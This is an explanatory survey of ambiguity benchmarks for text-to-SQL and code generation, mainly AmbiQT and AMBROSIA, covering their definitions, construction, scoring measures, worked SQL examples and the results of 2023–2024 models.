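# Ambiguity benchmarks for text-to-SQL and code generation

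## What does it mean for a request to have several correct queries or programs?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, a language for retrieving data from relational databases. Code generation is the wider task of turning a description into a program. In both tasks, a request can have more than one correct answer, because two queries or programs can fit its wording and still give different results. An ambiguity benchmark is a collection of such requests, each paired with the queries or programs that fit it. Researchers use it to see how a language model responds to ambiguous requests.

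A relational database stores data in tables, each with named columns and one row per item. Some columns hold values that point to rows in another table. The schema consists of the tables, their columns and the links between them. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) describes text-to-SQL as a task in which a system takes a question and a schema and produces a query, which the database runs to answer the question.

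Most benchmarks pair each question with a single reference (or "gold") query. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the system's query and the reference query return the same result on the same database. Hazoom, Malik and Bogin (2021), in *Text-to-SQL in the Wild*, point to two weaknesses of this measure. A wrong query can return the right result by luck, and an ambiguous question can have a sound query whose result differs from the reference. In the second case, the system is penalised for choosing a different interpretation from the one the benchmark's makers had in mind. *AmbiSQL* (2025), a demonstration system that asks users about unclear questions, is also motivated by the mismatch between several valid interpretations and a single stored answer.

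### One question, two queries

"What activities does each gym offer?" is an example from Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, a benchmark of ambiguous database questions. Suppose that a small database has one table, `offers`, with two gyms that both teach yoga:

| gym | class |
|---|---|
| Northside | yoga |
| Northside | boxing |
| Riverside | yoga |
| Riverside | pilates |

Most people would take the gyms one at a time and want the programme of each. The query for that interpretation is short. `SELECT` names the columns to show and `FROM` names the table:

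```sql
SELECT gym, class
FROM offers;
```

The result is all four rows: Northside with yoga and boxing, Riverside with yoga and pilates. Linguists call this the distributive interpretation.

The question can also ask what the gyms have in common, that is, which activities every gym offers. This collective interpretation needs a different query:

```sql
SELECT class
FROM offers
GROUP BY class
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT gym) =
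       (SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT gym) FROM offers);
```

`GROUP BY` gathers the rows for each class. `HAVING` then keeps a class only if the number of different gyms that teach it equals the number of gyms in the whole table, which is two here. The query returns a single row, yoga.

Both queries are correct and run without errors. A system scores zero on this question if it answers "yoga" when the reference is the first query, or returns the full programme when the reference is the second.

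### The definition, and what falls outside it

Saparina and Lapata define ambiguity in two steps. Two queries are non-equivalent if they produce different results when run, apart from differences in layout or format. Now take a database *D* whose schema and contents are known, and let *Q* be the set of non-equivalent queries that someone could write for it. A function *f* assigns to each question *s* the queries in *Q* that fit it. The question is ambiguous if that set has at least two members:

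|*f*(*s*)| ≥ 2

For the gym question the set contains the two queries above, so its size is two.

Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying *f*, because somebody has to decide which queries fit a question and the definition gives no rule for doing so. The definition also weights all interpretations equally, so one that only one speaker in fifty would think of counts as much as the obvious one. The collective interpretation of the gym question is arguably one of these unlikely interpretations, since many English speakers would say "all the gyms" if they wanted the common classes. In their AmbiQT benchmark, Bhaskar and colleagues aim instead for pairs of queries that are similarly relevant to the question.

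Saparina and Lapata consider only ambiguity that comes from how a person phrases a question and that the database does not resolve. They deliberately exclude the output format (including whether extra columns are acceptable), the treatment of missing values (NULL in SQL), and cases where the system does not know what the database contains.

Other benchmarks draw this line elsewhere. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), in which a system can converse with a simulated user, has a separate class of "implementation-level" ambiguity for requests whose general aim is clear but whose query still requires a decision about rounding, missing values, duplicates or ranking. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats rounding and ties for first place as conventions. It fixes them once for the whole data set and states them in the instructions to the model, because almost every question would be ambiguous if such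 choices counted. The same question can therefore be ambiguous in one benchmark and unambiguous in another, which is a good reason not to compare the benchmarks' ambiguity rates directly.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) calls two queries non-equivalent if their results would differ for some possible contents of the database. For example, a question might ask for an arena's capacity when the table has separate columns for standing and seating capacity. If both columns currently hold the same number, the two queries return the same result, so the question is not ambiguous under the AMBROSIA definition. It is still ambiguous under the ABISS definition, because the numbers could later differ. *ABISS* also lets *f* depend on a store of outside knowledge. A note defining a student's performance as the average grade can remove an ambiguity that the schema alone would leave open.

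The test for general-purpose programs is stricter still. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) treats two programs as equivalent if they produce identical outputs on all valid inputs, and calls a specification ambiguous if it has several plausible interpretations that are not equivalent. One example is a request to delete "repeating" connections from a list. Given the list A–B, A–B, B–C, one program removes every connection that occurs more than once and returns only B–C. Another removes only the second and later copies and returns A–B, B–C. The two programs agree on any list without repeats, so a test that uses only such lists would miss the ambiguity. Because nobody can run a program on every valid input, Jia and colleagues have a language model write test inputs, then group the programs by their outputs. Two programs that agree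 on those inputs may still differ on others.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

The names in the schema are the simplest source of ambiguity. In an example from *Know What I don’t Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a user asks for the "top rating movie", and the table has columns for the IMDB rating, the Rotten Tomatoes rating and the content rating. Stored values can also be ambiguous. In another example from the paper, "Jack" appears in one column as an engineer and in another as a constructor. Tables can overlap too. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a database that keeps email addresses in one table of persons and postal addresses in a second, so a request for someone's "address" may or may not require the system to combine the two.

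A request can also be ambiguous because of its sentence structure, even when every word has a clear counterpart in the schema. The gym question has scope ambiguity because it is unclear how much of the sentence "each" covers. In attachment ambiguity, it is unclear which part of the sentence a modifier belongs to. If someone asks for the screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the contract condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors. Under the second interpretation, the query returns screenwriters on any kind of contract.

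Vagueness has two meanings in this literature. For Saparina and Lapata, a vague question refers to an imprecise set of things. For example, "banking institution" might mean the bank, the branch, or both. Sullutrone and colleagues use the word only for terms without a clear boundary, such as "recent" courses. The difference matters for testing because a benchmark can store a reference query for each of the three readings of "banking institution", but no finite list of queries can cover every number of days that "recent" could mean.

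A request can also leave open how to calculate a number. Hu and colleagues give the example "What was the total sales revenue?", where the answer depends on whether refunded, cancelled and partly returned orders count. Their question about how many GitHub issues were "opened in 2025" is less obviously ambiguous. It may or may not include old issues that somebody reopened that year, and a user could easily read the figure without suspecting that the question had two interpretations.

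These sources overlap, since ambiguity depends on both the words and the database. "New York" may mean the city or the state, but only the city reading is possible if the database has a city column and no state column. A phrase that is precise in English can become ambiguous when several columns hold the same kind of address. Hu and colleagues therefore sort ambiguities into eight combinations, based on their origin in language (the meaning of words or the structure of the sentence) and the part of the query they change (column, table, value or computation).

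### What looks like ambiguity and is not

An unanswerable question has no fitting query, so *f*(*s*) is empty in the notation above. Sullutrone and colleagues give the example of a university database that lists teachers and courses but has no link between them, so no query can answer the routine-sounding request "List the professors for the course 'database'". Asking the user what they meant would not help, so the system should tell them what the database lacks.

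A missing requirement, something the user needs but the request never mentions, is harder to separate from ambiguity. Hazoom and colleagues found that some people who wrote queries on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, filtered out a special "Community" account from vote counts without saying so in the description. The description leaves out a condition, but none of its words has two meanings. "List the students in my department" also omits a fact, the user's department, yet Sullutrone and colleagues class it as ambiguous because each department yields its own valid query and the user can resolve it with one word.

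The benchmark may also be at fault. In the Stack Exchange data, Hazoom and colleagues found the description "users in Brazil" paired with a query that searched for users in Russia. That request has only one interpretation, and the reference query is wrong. They inspected 2,000 examples by hand, kept 1,024 unchanged and repaired 690. Someone has to read the question and the query to tell a faulty reference from an ambiguous request, because in both cases the score shows only that a correct answer failed to match.

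### Listing, choosing silently, asking

A system that receives an ambiguous request can list the interpretations, each with its query or result, or it can ask a clarifying question. It can also make a silent choice, which means returning the answer for one interpretation without mentioning the others.

A silent choice requires nothing from the user at the time, but if it is wrong, someone may later act on a figure that answers a different question. Older systems made such choices routinely. In a test reported in *PRACTIQ* (2024), a data set of conversations about databases, the system DIN-SQL was given 53 questions in which the column to display was ambiguous, and in 49 of them its query used one of the candidate columns. DIN-SQL was not designed to handle such questions, so the result shows the default behaviour of a system of that period, not what later models can do.

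With a list of queries, the user doesn't have to formulate anything, but the list grows quickly. Three ambiguous phrases with two interpretations each produce eight complete queries, and the user has to spot the differences between them. Asking the user to clarify avoids the long list but takes time and some thought. The effort can be worthwhile, since Wang and colleagues report that users could correct 90% of the ambiguous or unanswerable questions in their study once they saw an explanation of the problem.

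Hu and colleagues roughly quantify this trade-off with a user simulator, a language model that is given the intended interpretation and answers the system's questions. They estimate effort from the number of tokens the simulator reads and writes. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the system under test, free conversation reached 43.7% execution accuracy at an effort of 34. Listing complete interpretations was less accurate and took more effort, at 28.9% and 39. The method that took the least effort asked one multiple-choice question for each ambiguous phrase, with a slider for open-ended thresholds, and reached 42.4% at an effort of 18. Token counts are a rough proxy for human attention, though a small study with real users found a similar pattern.

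A system can sometimes answer an ambiguous request without choosing one interpretation. If "revenue" could mean gross or net, a table with a column for each covers both meanings, and Hu and colleagues count such an answer as correct and requiring no effort.

### How often real questions are ambiguous

Bhaskar and colleagues write that up to 87% of queries on the Stack Exchange database are underspecified, and that 11% of queries in another study had ambiguous column names. These figures recur in this field and have real sources, but they mean something narrower than the citation suggests.

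The 87% comes from 2021, when Hazoom and colleagues took a random sample of 100 pairs of descriptions and queries and marked 87 as underspecified or containing a hidden assumption. In equal samples from Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, and ATIS, an older collection of questions about air travel, the counts were 14 and 15. But a pair was marked whenever any part of the query was missing from the description or ambiguous in it, so the Community account counts, and so does an unstated choice of columns to display. The descriptions in the first sample were also mostly titles people wrote for their own saved queries. A title can be less complete than a request to somebody else, which probably raises the number. The 87% is a fair measure of how much people leave unsaid, but at best an upper limit for ambiguity in the sense used here.

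The 11% comes from a study by Wang and colleagues, who collected about 3,000 questions on which a commercial text-to-SQL product had failed. According to the 2023 revision of their paper, nearly 20% of the questions were problematic, and 55% of those were ambiguous, or about 11% of all the failures. Ambiguous column names made up 45% of the problematic questions, or about 9% of the failures. AmbiQT's claim therefore fits the total for all ambiguity better than the total for columns, although Bhaskar and colleagues cite the 2022 version, whose figures may have differed. Saparina and Lapata overstate the result more when they cite the same study for the claim that over half of a parser's failures are due to ambiguity, because the 55% applies only to the problematic questions.

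A share measured only among failed questions also doesn't show the share among all questions. It probably misses the cases that matter most here, in which the product silently chose an interpretation, the result looked reasonable and no one recorded a failure.

The 2026 benchmarks do not provide a better count. Sullutrone and colleagues refer only to "a substantial fraction" of user questions. Hu and colleagues had a language model generate 180 candidate questions for each of six databases and kept those that were realistic and truly ambiguous, so the proportion kept reflects their selection rather than how often users ask ambiguous questions. They report that fully annotating one question took 2.5 hours. Judging only whether a question is ambiguous would take less time, but it would still require someone who knows the database well enough to notice that "opened" might include "reopened".

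## How does AmbiQT test whether a system finds both valid queries?

AmbiQT tests whether both valid queries appear among the five that a system ranks highest. It has 3,046 questions in English, each with exactly two reference queries. Bhaskar and colleagues started with questions that already had one reference query and changed the databases until a second query was also valid. This avoided most of the work of finding every ambiguity in a real question and writing a query for each interpretation, which can take an expert hours.

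### Changing the database and keeping the question

The questions come from Spider, where many of them repeat the column names word for word. A question with the phrase "born state", for example, goes with a column called `born_state`. Bhaskar and colleagues could have made the wording vaguer, but editing the schema gave them more control. They made four kinds of change, which Bhaskar and colleagues illustrate with these examples (the join is written out here without abbreviations):

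| Type | Questions | Example | One query | The other query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column synonyms | 1,240 | "List the ids of all students." | `SELECT admission_number FROM students` | `SELECT roll_number FROM students` |
| Table synonyms | 1,417 | "How many singers do we have?" | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM performer` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM artist` |
| Split tables | 288 | "What are the makers and models?" | `SELECT maker, model FROM model` | `SELECT model_maker.maker, model.model FROM model JOIN model_maker ON model.model_id = model_maker.model_id` |
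| Precomputed aggregates | 101 | "Find the average weight for each pet type." | `SELECT avg_weight, pettype FROM pets_weight` | `SELECT AVG(weight), pettype FROM pets GROUP BY pettype` |

For the column synonyms, the researchers asked ChatGPT for two alternative names for each column. They replaced the original column with two new ones under those names and wrote a version of the reference query for each. If they had kept the original name, it would often have appeared in the question and made one interpretation the obvious choice. They changed one column at a time and created up to three new examples from each original. The table synonyms also use pairs of names from ChatGPT.

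The split tables depend on joins, which combine rows from two tables that share an identifier. Where the original query displayed at least two columns of one table, the researchers created a small extra table that held one of those columns and the row identifiers. A system can then read the maker directly from `model` or get it by joining with `model_maker`. This change imitates production databases, where engineers often split large tables to speed up access.

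Some questions call for an aggregate, which is a figure computed from many rows, such as an average or a total. For these questions, the researchers added a table with the average, sum, minimum and maximum precomputed. Data warehouses often store such figures. For instance, "total rice production" may be a column that already contains the total, but text-to-SQL models tended to add up rows whenever the word "total" appeared.

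Two of the four ambiguity types, column names and table names, account for 87% of the questions, so an average over the whole benchmark mostly measures how systems handle synonyms.

Wang and colleagues used a similar method in 2022 for NoisySP, a data set of about 23,000 ambiguous and unanswerable questions about single tables. To make a question ambiguous, they replaced a column its query used with two related ones, such as "Score" with "Our Score" and "Opponent Score". NoisySP labels the ambiguous words in the question but does not list a query for each interpretation, so it can test whether a system notices an ambiguity but not whether the system can write both queries.

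### Do the two queries give different results?

NoisySP's two scores are different facts, so a user who gets the wrong one is misinformed. Some of the cases that motivated AmbiQT carry the same risk. For example, a question about undernourished children is ambiguous if a database has one column for underweight children and another for stunted growth. The examples that use ChatGPT's synonyms are often weaker because the paired names, such as "artist" and "performer" or "nationality" and "citizenship", mean much the same thing.

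Saparina and Lapata object that AmbiQT creates table ambiguity by copying and renaming tables, which duplicates the data. Their example is a film database with identical tables of screenwriters and scriptwriters, which would support ambiguous questions but which nobody would design. Bhaskar and colleagues include this type of ambiguity because table names often overlap in databases merged from several sources. But merged sources would usually contain somewhat different rows, so the choice of table would change the answer.

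The same problem affects the split tables and the precomputed aggregates. If the copied column and the stored averages are accurate, both queries give the same figures. Such a question is not ambiguous under the AMBROSIA definition, and a user who received only one answer would lose nothing. For these questions, AmbiQT tests whether a system considers another way of writing the query, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the system protects users from a wrong interpretation.

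### Scoring a list of five queries

AmbiQT has two main measures. EitherInTopK is the share of questions for which at least one reference query appears among the top *k* outputs. BothInTopK, also called coverage, is the share for which both appear. Bhaskar and colleagues set *k* to five and count an output as a match if it returns the same results as a reference query, as in execution accuracy.

Duplicated data could undermine this comparison. If both reference queries returned the same rows, any output that matched one would also match the other, and the two measures would be equal. The published values are far apart, so the scoring must have separated most of the pairs. The researchers also report exact set match, which compares the parts of the queries instead of their results. For T5-3B, one of the systems they tested, coverage on the column questions was 11.7% by results and 12.2% by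 exact set match, so the low coverage is not a side effect of comparing results.

A more serious weakness is that some reference queries return no rows, so a faulty query that also returns no rows counts as correct. Saparina and Lapata (2025) removed the examples with empty results when they evaluated a new method on AmbiQT in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, which left about 1,800 of the roughly 3,000. The 2023 scores based on query results include more than a thousand such examples, so small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is better.

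Neither measure penalises wrong answers. A list with both reference queries and three meaningless ones gets full marks, although a user would have to work out which three to ignore. A system also doesn't have to recognise that a question is ambiguous. It can return five varied queries for every question, even those with only one interpretation.

### What the 2023 systems found

Bhaskar and colleagues tested systems that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. T5-3B is a language model with three billion parameters, in a version trained on Spider. Flan T5-XL is a variant of it with the same training. RESDSQL was the most accurate system on Spider that did not use ChatGPT or GPT-4. Codex was OpenAI's model for code. LogicalBeam is the researchers' own method, described below. Each cell gives EitherInTopK followed by BothInTopK, in percent:

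| System | Columns | Tables | Joins | Aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 59.0 / 11.7 | 57.9 / 21.9 | 86.8 / 27.8 | 58.4 / 15.8 |
| Flan T5-XL | 60.7 / 8.7 | 59.7 / 15.1 | 86.1 / 22.6 | 49.5 / 2.9 |
| RESDSQL | 51.0 / 10.8 | 33.8 / 6.4 | 68.8 / 0.0 | 42.6 / 8.9 |
| Codex | 55.6 / 10.4 | 59.8 / 14.3 | 83.7 / 43.8 | 77.2 / 24.7 |
| ChatGPT | 52.7 / 22.7 | 55.7 / 37.3 | 77.8 / 15.6 | 57.4 / 8.9 |
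| LogicalBeam | 66.6 / 28.0 | 67.3 / 42.6 | 87.2 / 59.4 | 64.4 / 24.8 |

Low coverage could simply mean that a system writes poor SQL. Dividing coverage by EitherInTopK removes much of this effect, because it shows how often a system that found one valid query also found the other. On the column questions, T5-3B had 11.7% coverage and 59.0% EitherInTopK, so when its list of five queries included a valid one, it included both about 20% of the time. For ChatGPT, the share was 43%.

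Such a list could mislead a user more than a single answer would, because five queries that all use the same column look like agreement even though the system has made the same unstated choice in each.

RESDSQL's coverage was especially poor given its accuracy on Spider. It never found both queries for a join question, and many of its outputs matched neither reference. T5-3B made similar mistakes. When a table stored averages, it sometimes wrote expressions such as `max(avg_age)`, the maximum of an average, which run without errors but don't answer a sensible question.

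### Why beam search returns variants of one query

All the systems in the table except ChatGPT and Codex produced their lists with some form of beam search. A language model writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Beam search with a width of ten keeps ten unfinished queries at once. It extends each with likely next tokens, scores every extension by multiplying the probabilities so far, and keeps the ten best. At the end it returns the complete queries with the highest scores.

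This works well when the aim is to find one good query. With an ambiguous question, the trouble starts at the token where the two interpretations diverge. One AmbiQT question asks for the names of high school students and the number of friends each has, and the table has the columns `full_name` and `given_name`. Suppose the model gives `given_name` a probability of 0.98 and `full_name` 0.01 (these numbers are invented). Every query that continues from `full_name` then starts with a score 98 times lower. A query that keeps `given_name` but groups the rows by the wrong column might score only ten or twenty times lower, so it ranks higher. Many small changes like this are possible, and five such queries are enough to fill the list.

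T5-3B's output for this question followed the pattern. Three of its five queries used `given_name` and differed in how they grouped or joined the rows. The other two used the invalid column names `name` and `giving_name`, so none used `full_name`.

Coverage generally fell as Bhaskar and colleagues widened the beam, because the search found more variants of the top-ranked query, and these pushed the alternative further down the list. Even returning three times as many queries brought only marginal gains, except on the table questions.

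Random sampling did worse still. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. T5-3B often gave a single token more than 99%, which left no other token to draw. For a question about singers' names, countries and ages, it returned the same query five times, with `nationality` and never `citizenship`. Nucleus sampling's coverage on the column questions was 2.5%, and another sampling method scored 0.0%. Any method that detects ambiguity from disagreement among a model's samples would also fail on a model this certain.

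ChatGPT had a similar problem when asked for its five best queries. For a question about the names of documents that use a certain template, all five queries selected `record_name` rather than `file_name` and differed mainly in the tables they joined.

### How LogicalBeam varies the query

Bhaskar and colleagues designed LogicalBeam to produce variety where it changes what a query means. To find those places, they examined T5-3B's mistakes on Spider. Apart from columns in the wrong order, the most common were missing or superfluous joins, missing columns, and wrong column or table names. LogicalBeam varies the number of joins, the number of displayed columns, and the names. It uses two models that the researchers trained on Spider, and it works as follows:

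1. The first model reads the question and the schema and writes a plan, which states how many joins the query needs and how many columns it displays. It then writes a template, which is a query with placeholders for names and values, such as `SELECT column FROM table`.
2. The program alters the plan by adding or removing one join, or one displayed column. This gives up to four further plans, since it skips impossible ones such as a plan with no columns.
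3. The first model writes a template for each altered plan. There are now at most five templates with different structures.
4. The second model fills in each template by beam search, but the search may branch only where a table or column name belongs, and only towards names in the schema. Everywhere else it takes the most probable token.
5. The program collects the two best queries from each template and the two best from ordinary beam search. It removes duplicates and returns the first five.

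For "What are the makers and models?", the first plan might have no joins and two columns, which leads to the query on `model` alone. An altered plan with one join forces a template that combines two tables, which the second model can fill with `model` and `model_maker`. The plan makes no difference for the student ids, where the second model has to choose a column name. Because the search can branch only at names, small changes elsewhere no longer take up places in the list.

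The researchers tested these parts by adding them one at a time to a simpler template-based method. Altered plans raised coverage on the join questions from 54.5% to 62.2% but left coverage on the column questions almost unchanged, at 16.0% and 16.1%. Restricted filling then raised coverage on the column questions to 28.0% and on the table questions from 28.2% to 42.6%, but lowered it on the join questions to 59.4% and on the aggregate questions from 30.7% to 24.8%. A likely reason for the drop is that the list holds only five queries, so more variety in names leaves less room for variety in structure.

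LogicalBeam applies the same variations to every question without detecting whether the question is ambiguous or which part of it is, and some of the results are useless. For a question about the average and maximum capacity of stadiums, one of its lists contains both reference queries and a query that is not valid SQL. But the variety helps with ordinary questions. LogicalBeam's top five queries included a correct one for 81.3% of Spider's development questions, compared with 78.2% for T5-3B.

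### Is it 2.5 times better?

Bhaskar and colleagues describe LogicalBeam as up to 2.5 times more effective than state-of-the-art models at generating both queries, and they put the improvement over the baselines at 1.5 to 2.5 times "across the board". Dividing its coverage by that of each other system gives a more mixed picture:

| LogicalBeam compared with | Columns | Tables | Joins | Aggregates |
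|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Flan T5-XL | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| RESDSQL | 2.6 | 6.7 | no ratio (0.0%) | 2.8 |
| Codex | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

LogicalBeam's advantage over T5-3B falls within the claimed range, and its advantage over some weaker systems exceeds it. But LogicalBeam is never more than 1.4 times better than the best competitor for each type of ambiguity. It ties with Codex on the aggregates, where their scores of 24.8% and 24.7% both amount to 25 of 101 questions, though Codex is slightly ahead by exact set match, at 23.8% to 22.8%.

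LogicalBeam has higher coverage than ChatGPT on the column questions, at 28.0% to 22.7%. Of the column questions for which a system found at least one valid query, LogicalBeam found both in 42% and ChatGPT in 43%. On the table questions, the shares are 63% and 67%. LogicalBeam therefore leads on names because it finds at least one valid query more often.

ChatGPT's scores also depended heavily on the prompt. The main comparison used a prompt with a worked example from Spider. With an example-free prompt adapted from earlier research, ChatGPT's coverage fell from 22.7% to 11.2% on the column questions and from 15.6% to zero on the joins. The drop on the column questions was larger than the gap between ChatGPT and LogicalBeam. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that ordinary beam search lacks useful variety, but much weaker evidence that a general language model needed a special search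 method to find both queries.

### How researchers use AmbiQT now

By 2025, Saparina and Lapata had used AmbiQT's method to make new examples from Spider's training questions and trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on them to write the queries. The model returned every reference query for 63.2% of AmbiQT questions but only 0.4% of those in AMBROSIA, where much of the ambiguity comes from sentence structure. Without that training, the same model did so for 12.3% of AmbiQT questions when told to list several queries. A model that scores high on AmbiQT may therefore have learned how the benchmark pairs its names, so the score is weak evidence that it can handle other kinds of ambiguity.

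Testing on AmbiQT without training on it avoids this problem. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran two methods developed for AMBROSIA on 1,911 AmbiQT questions. IntentRL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, found both results for 52.5% of them, and their own method, which prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so for 43.9%. Each found at least one result for about 86%. Both methods therefore missed the second interpretation in a large share of the questions they could otherwise answer. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 results because they cover fewer questions.

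Researchers have also used AmbiQT to test clarifying questions. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025), a simulated user answers these questions using the benchmark's annotations. The task is fairly easy on AmbiQT because each question has only two reference queries, so one well-chosen yes-or-no question can decide between them. Hu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for inserting a few preset types of ambiguity into altered databases, whereas realistic questions often contain several ambiguous phrases that interact. In ARCS, which uses unaltered databases, 101 questions have 413 different queries, or about four each. One yes-or-no question would often not be enough to choose among them, and a list of five queries would be too short for some questions.

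## How does AMBROSIA test ambiguity in the wording of a question?

AMBROSIA tests whether a model can write a separate query for each interpretation of an ambiguously worded question. Saparina and Lapata had a language model generate new databases around the ambiguities they wanted to test, rather than altering existing ones as in AmbiQT. People then wrote 1,277 ambiguous questions about these databases, along with an unambiguous question for each interpretation. The unambiguous questions test whether a model can write the query when the wording is clear.

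### Scope, attachment and vagueness

The gym question is AMBROSIA's example of scope ambiguity. Other quantifiers, such as "every" and "all", can cause the same doubt.

For attachment ambiguity, Saparina and Lapata use the request "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire". The database has one table for screenwriters and another for editors, shown together here:

| table | name | contract |
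|---|---|---|
| screenwriters | Liam Roy | Royalty |
| screenwriters | Jane Smith | Work-for-Hire |
| editors | Emma Brown | Employment |
| editors | Lee Smith | Work-for-Hire |

If the contract condition applies to both groups, the phrase has what linguists call high attachment, because it belongs with the verb "show". The query filters both tables, and `UNION` combines the results into one list:

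```sql
SELECT screenwriters.name
FROM screenwriters
WHERE screenwriters.contract = 'Work-for-Hire'
UNION
SELECT editors.name
FROM editors
WHERE editors.contract = 'Work-for-Hire';
```

The result is Jane Smith and Lee Smith. With low attachment, the condition applies only to the editors, so the query has no `WHERE` line for the screenwriters and the result also includes Liam Roy. The list contains only names, so a user who wanted people on work-for-hire contracts couldn't tell from it that he doesn't belong. AMBROSIA includes the same ambiguity with relative clauses ("writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts") and adjectives ("work-for-hire editors and screenwriters").

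A vague question has only one grammatical structure, but what it refers to is unclear. For example, "Who issued CD Special?" is about a savings product that the database links to a bank, Nexus, and to one of its branches, East Side. The question has three reference queries: one returns the bank, one returns the branch, and one returns both. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of a question about the "required experience" for a job, where the database has one column for the minimum number of years and another for the preferred number.

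Saparina and Lapata leave out words with unrelated meanings, such as "Mississippi" for the river or the state, which they consider less common in this setting.

### Generating databases that keep the question ambiguous

Few existing databases would support these questions. If no class appeared in every gym's programme, the collective query would return nothing. If all the screenwriters had work-for-hire contracts, high and low attachment would give the same list. Saparina and Lapata therefore decided what structure each ambiguity needs and built the databases to fit it.

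AMBROSIA covers 16 domains, including banking, filmmaking and journalism, and uses a template for each type of ambiguity. The scope template describes entities that each have many components, including one that many of the entities share. The attachment template describes two classes that have a property in common, and a member of each class with the same value for that property. The vagueness template pairs a question with two general categories of answer. The researchers gave each template and ten completed examples to OpenChat, an open model with seven billion parameters, and prompted it to generate 50 more in a given domain. One generated example described screenwriters and editors as creative roles that both have a contract type.

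The researchers inspected 1,883 such suggestions and kept 881 (47%). Suggestions for vagueness needed the most filtering. For example, when a question asked about a film's special effects, the model suggested "CGI" and "Practical Effects", which are sensible answers but unlikely names for tables or columns. Another suggestion paired "Major Studio" with "Indie Producer", although the same film rarely has both.

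OpenChat then wrote the SQL statements that create the tables and fill them with rows. For attachment ambiguity, the instructions required each class to include someone who has the shared value and someone who doesn't. Liam Roy is a screenwriter without it, and if he were missing, the two interpretations would give the same result. Saparina and Lapata discarded statements that failed to run or didn't follow the required layout. They could add some missing links automatically, such as those needed for every gym to offer yoga. They also removed databases that looked unnatural, which left 846 with an average of five tables each.

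### Writing the questions and reference queries

For scope and attachment ambiguity, a program produced the two reference queries from templates, along with a clumsy draft question such as "What Name of Classes do we have for every Gyms?" Twenty people recruited through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, rewrote the drafts as natural questions and wrote an unambiguous version for each interpretation. All were native English speakers who knew SQL or had experience managing databases.

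Vague questions can lead to very different queries, so the researchers didn't use query templates for them. Instead, they simplified the databases, for example by merging the bank and branch tables into one called "Banking Institution". Ten people with SQL experience wrote questions and queries for these simpler databases. The researchers then restored the original tables and turned each query into two or three, one per interpretation. The vague questions may be more natural than the scope and attachment questions, because only thescope and attachment writers were asked to be ambiguous.

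Finally, the researchers ran the reference queries to check that each returned some data and that queries for the same question returned different results. AmbiQT does not include these checks.

| Type | Ambiguous questions | Unambiguous versions | Domains | Database layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 501 | 1,002 | 13 | 1 |
| Attachment | 362 | 724 | 8 | 4 |
| Vagueness | 414 | 1,239 | 16 | 2 |

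AMBROSIA contains 1,277 ambiguous questions and 2,965 unambiguous versions of them, each version with its own query. Saparina and Lapata also mention 4,242 queries, but that number is the sum of the two totals and counts some queries more than once. All the scope and attachment questions have two interpretations, so 411 of the 414 vague questions must have three for the counts to add up.

### Recall, precision and AllFound

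Suppose a question has two reference queries and a model silently chooses one interpretation, returning a single query that matches one of the references. Recall is the share of reference interpretations that the model found, here 1/2. Precision is the share of returned queries that are correct, here 1. AllFound, the same measure as coverage in AmbiQT, is 0 for this question because one interpretation is missing. If the model also returned a faulty query, precision would fall to 1/2 and the other two scores would stay the same. For an unambiguous question, recall is the same as ordinary execution accuracy.

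The scoring treats each result as a set of values, so the order of the columns doesn't matter. It also accepts some differences in structure. For example, a query that put Thomas Newman's sound designs and music scores in two columns matched a reference query that listed them in one. But a query pairing every gym with every class would apparently also count as correct, because it returns the same values as the real programme. Saparina and Lapata found that false matches were rare.

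AMBROSIA's scoring is strict about answers that combine several interpretations. For "Who issued CD Special?", a table with both the bank and the branch matches only one of the three reference queries, so recall is 1/3 and AllFound is 0, even though the user has both facts. The same table would be correct under the ARCS rules of Hu and colleagues.

### What the 2024 models found

Saparina and Lapata tested six models that are now several generations old. The prompt warned that questions could be ambiguous and asked for all possible queries without explanations. It also contained the entire database. The results, in percent, are:

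| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Recall, unambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, unambiguous | AllFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 7B | 15.5 | 36.8 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 37.9 | 0.1 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 17.9 | 44.1 | 34.3 | 40.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.7 | 64.5 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.7 | 61.6 | 40.2 | 52.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 63.4 | 51.1 | 59.6 | 0.4 |

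OpenChat had the lowest recall, so it gained no visible advantage from having generated the databases. Llama 3 70B found the most interpretations but returned all of them (AllFound) for under 2% of questions. An ordinary prompt with beam search, keeping five outputs as in AmbiQT, did slightly worse, with 28.0% recall on ambiguous questions and 1.4% AllFound.

The large gap between the two recall columns partly follows from how recall works. A model that wrote one correct query per question and stopped there would get half its usual recall on questions with two interpretations. The results for Llama 3 70B by type show how close it came to this:

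| Type | Recall, ambiguous | Recall, unambiguous | AllFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 41.5 | 90.4 | 2.9 |
| Attachment | 12.7 | 24.0 | 0.3 |
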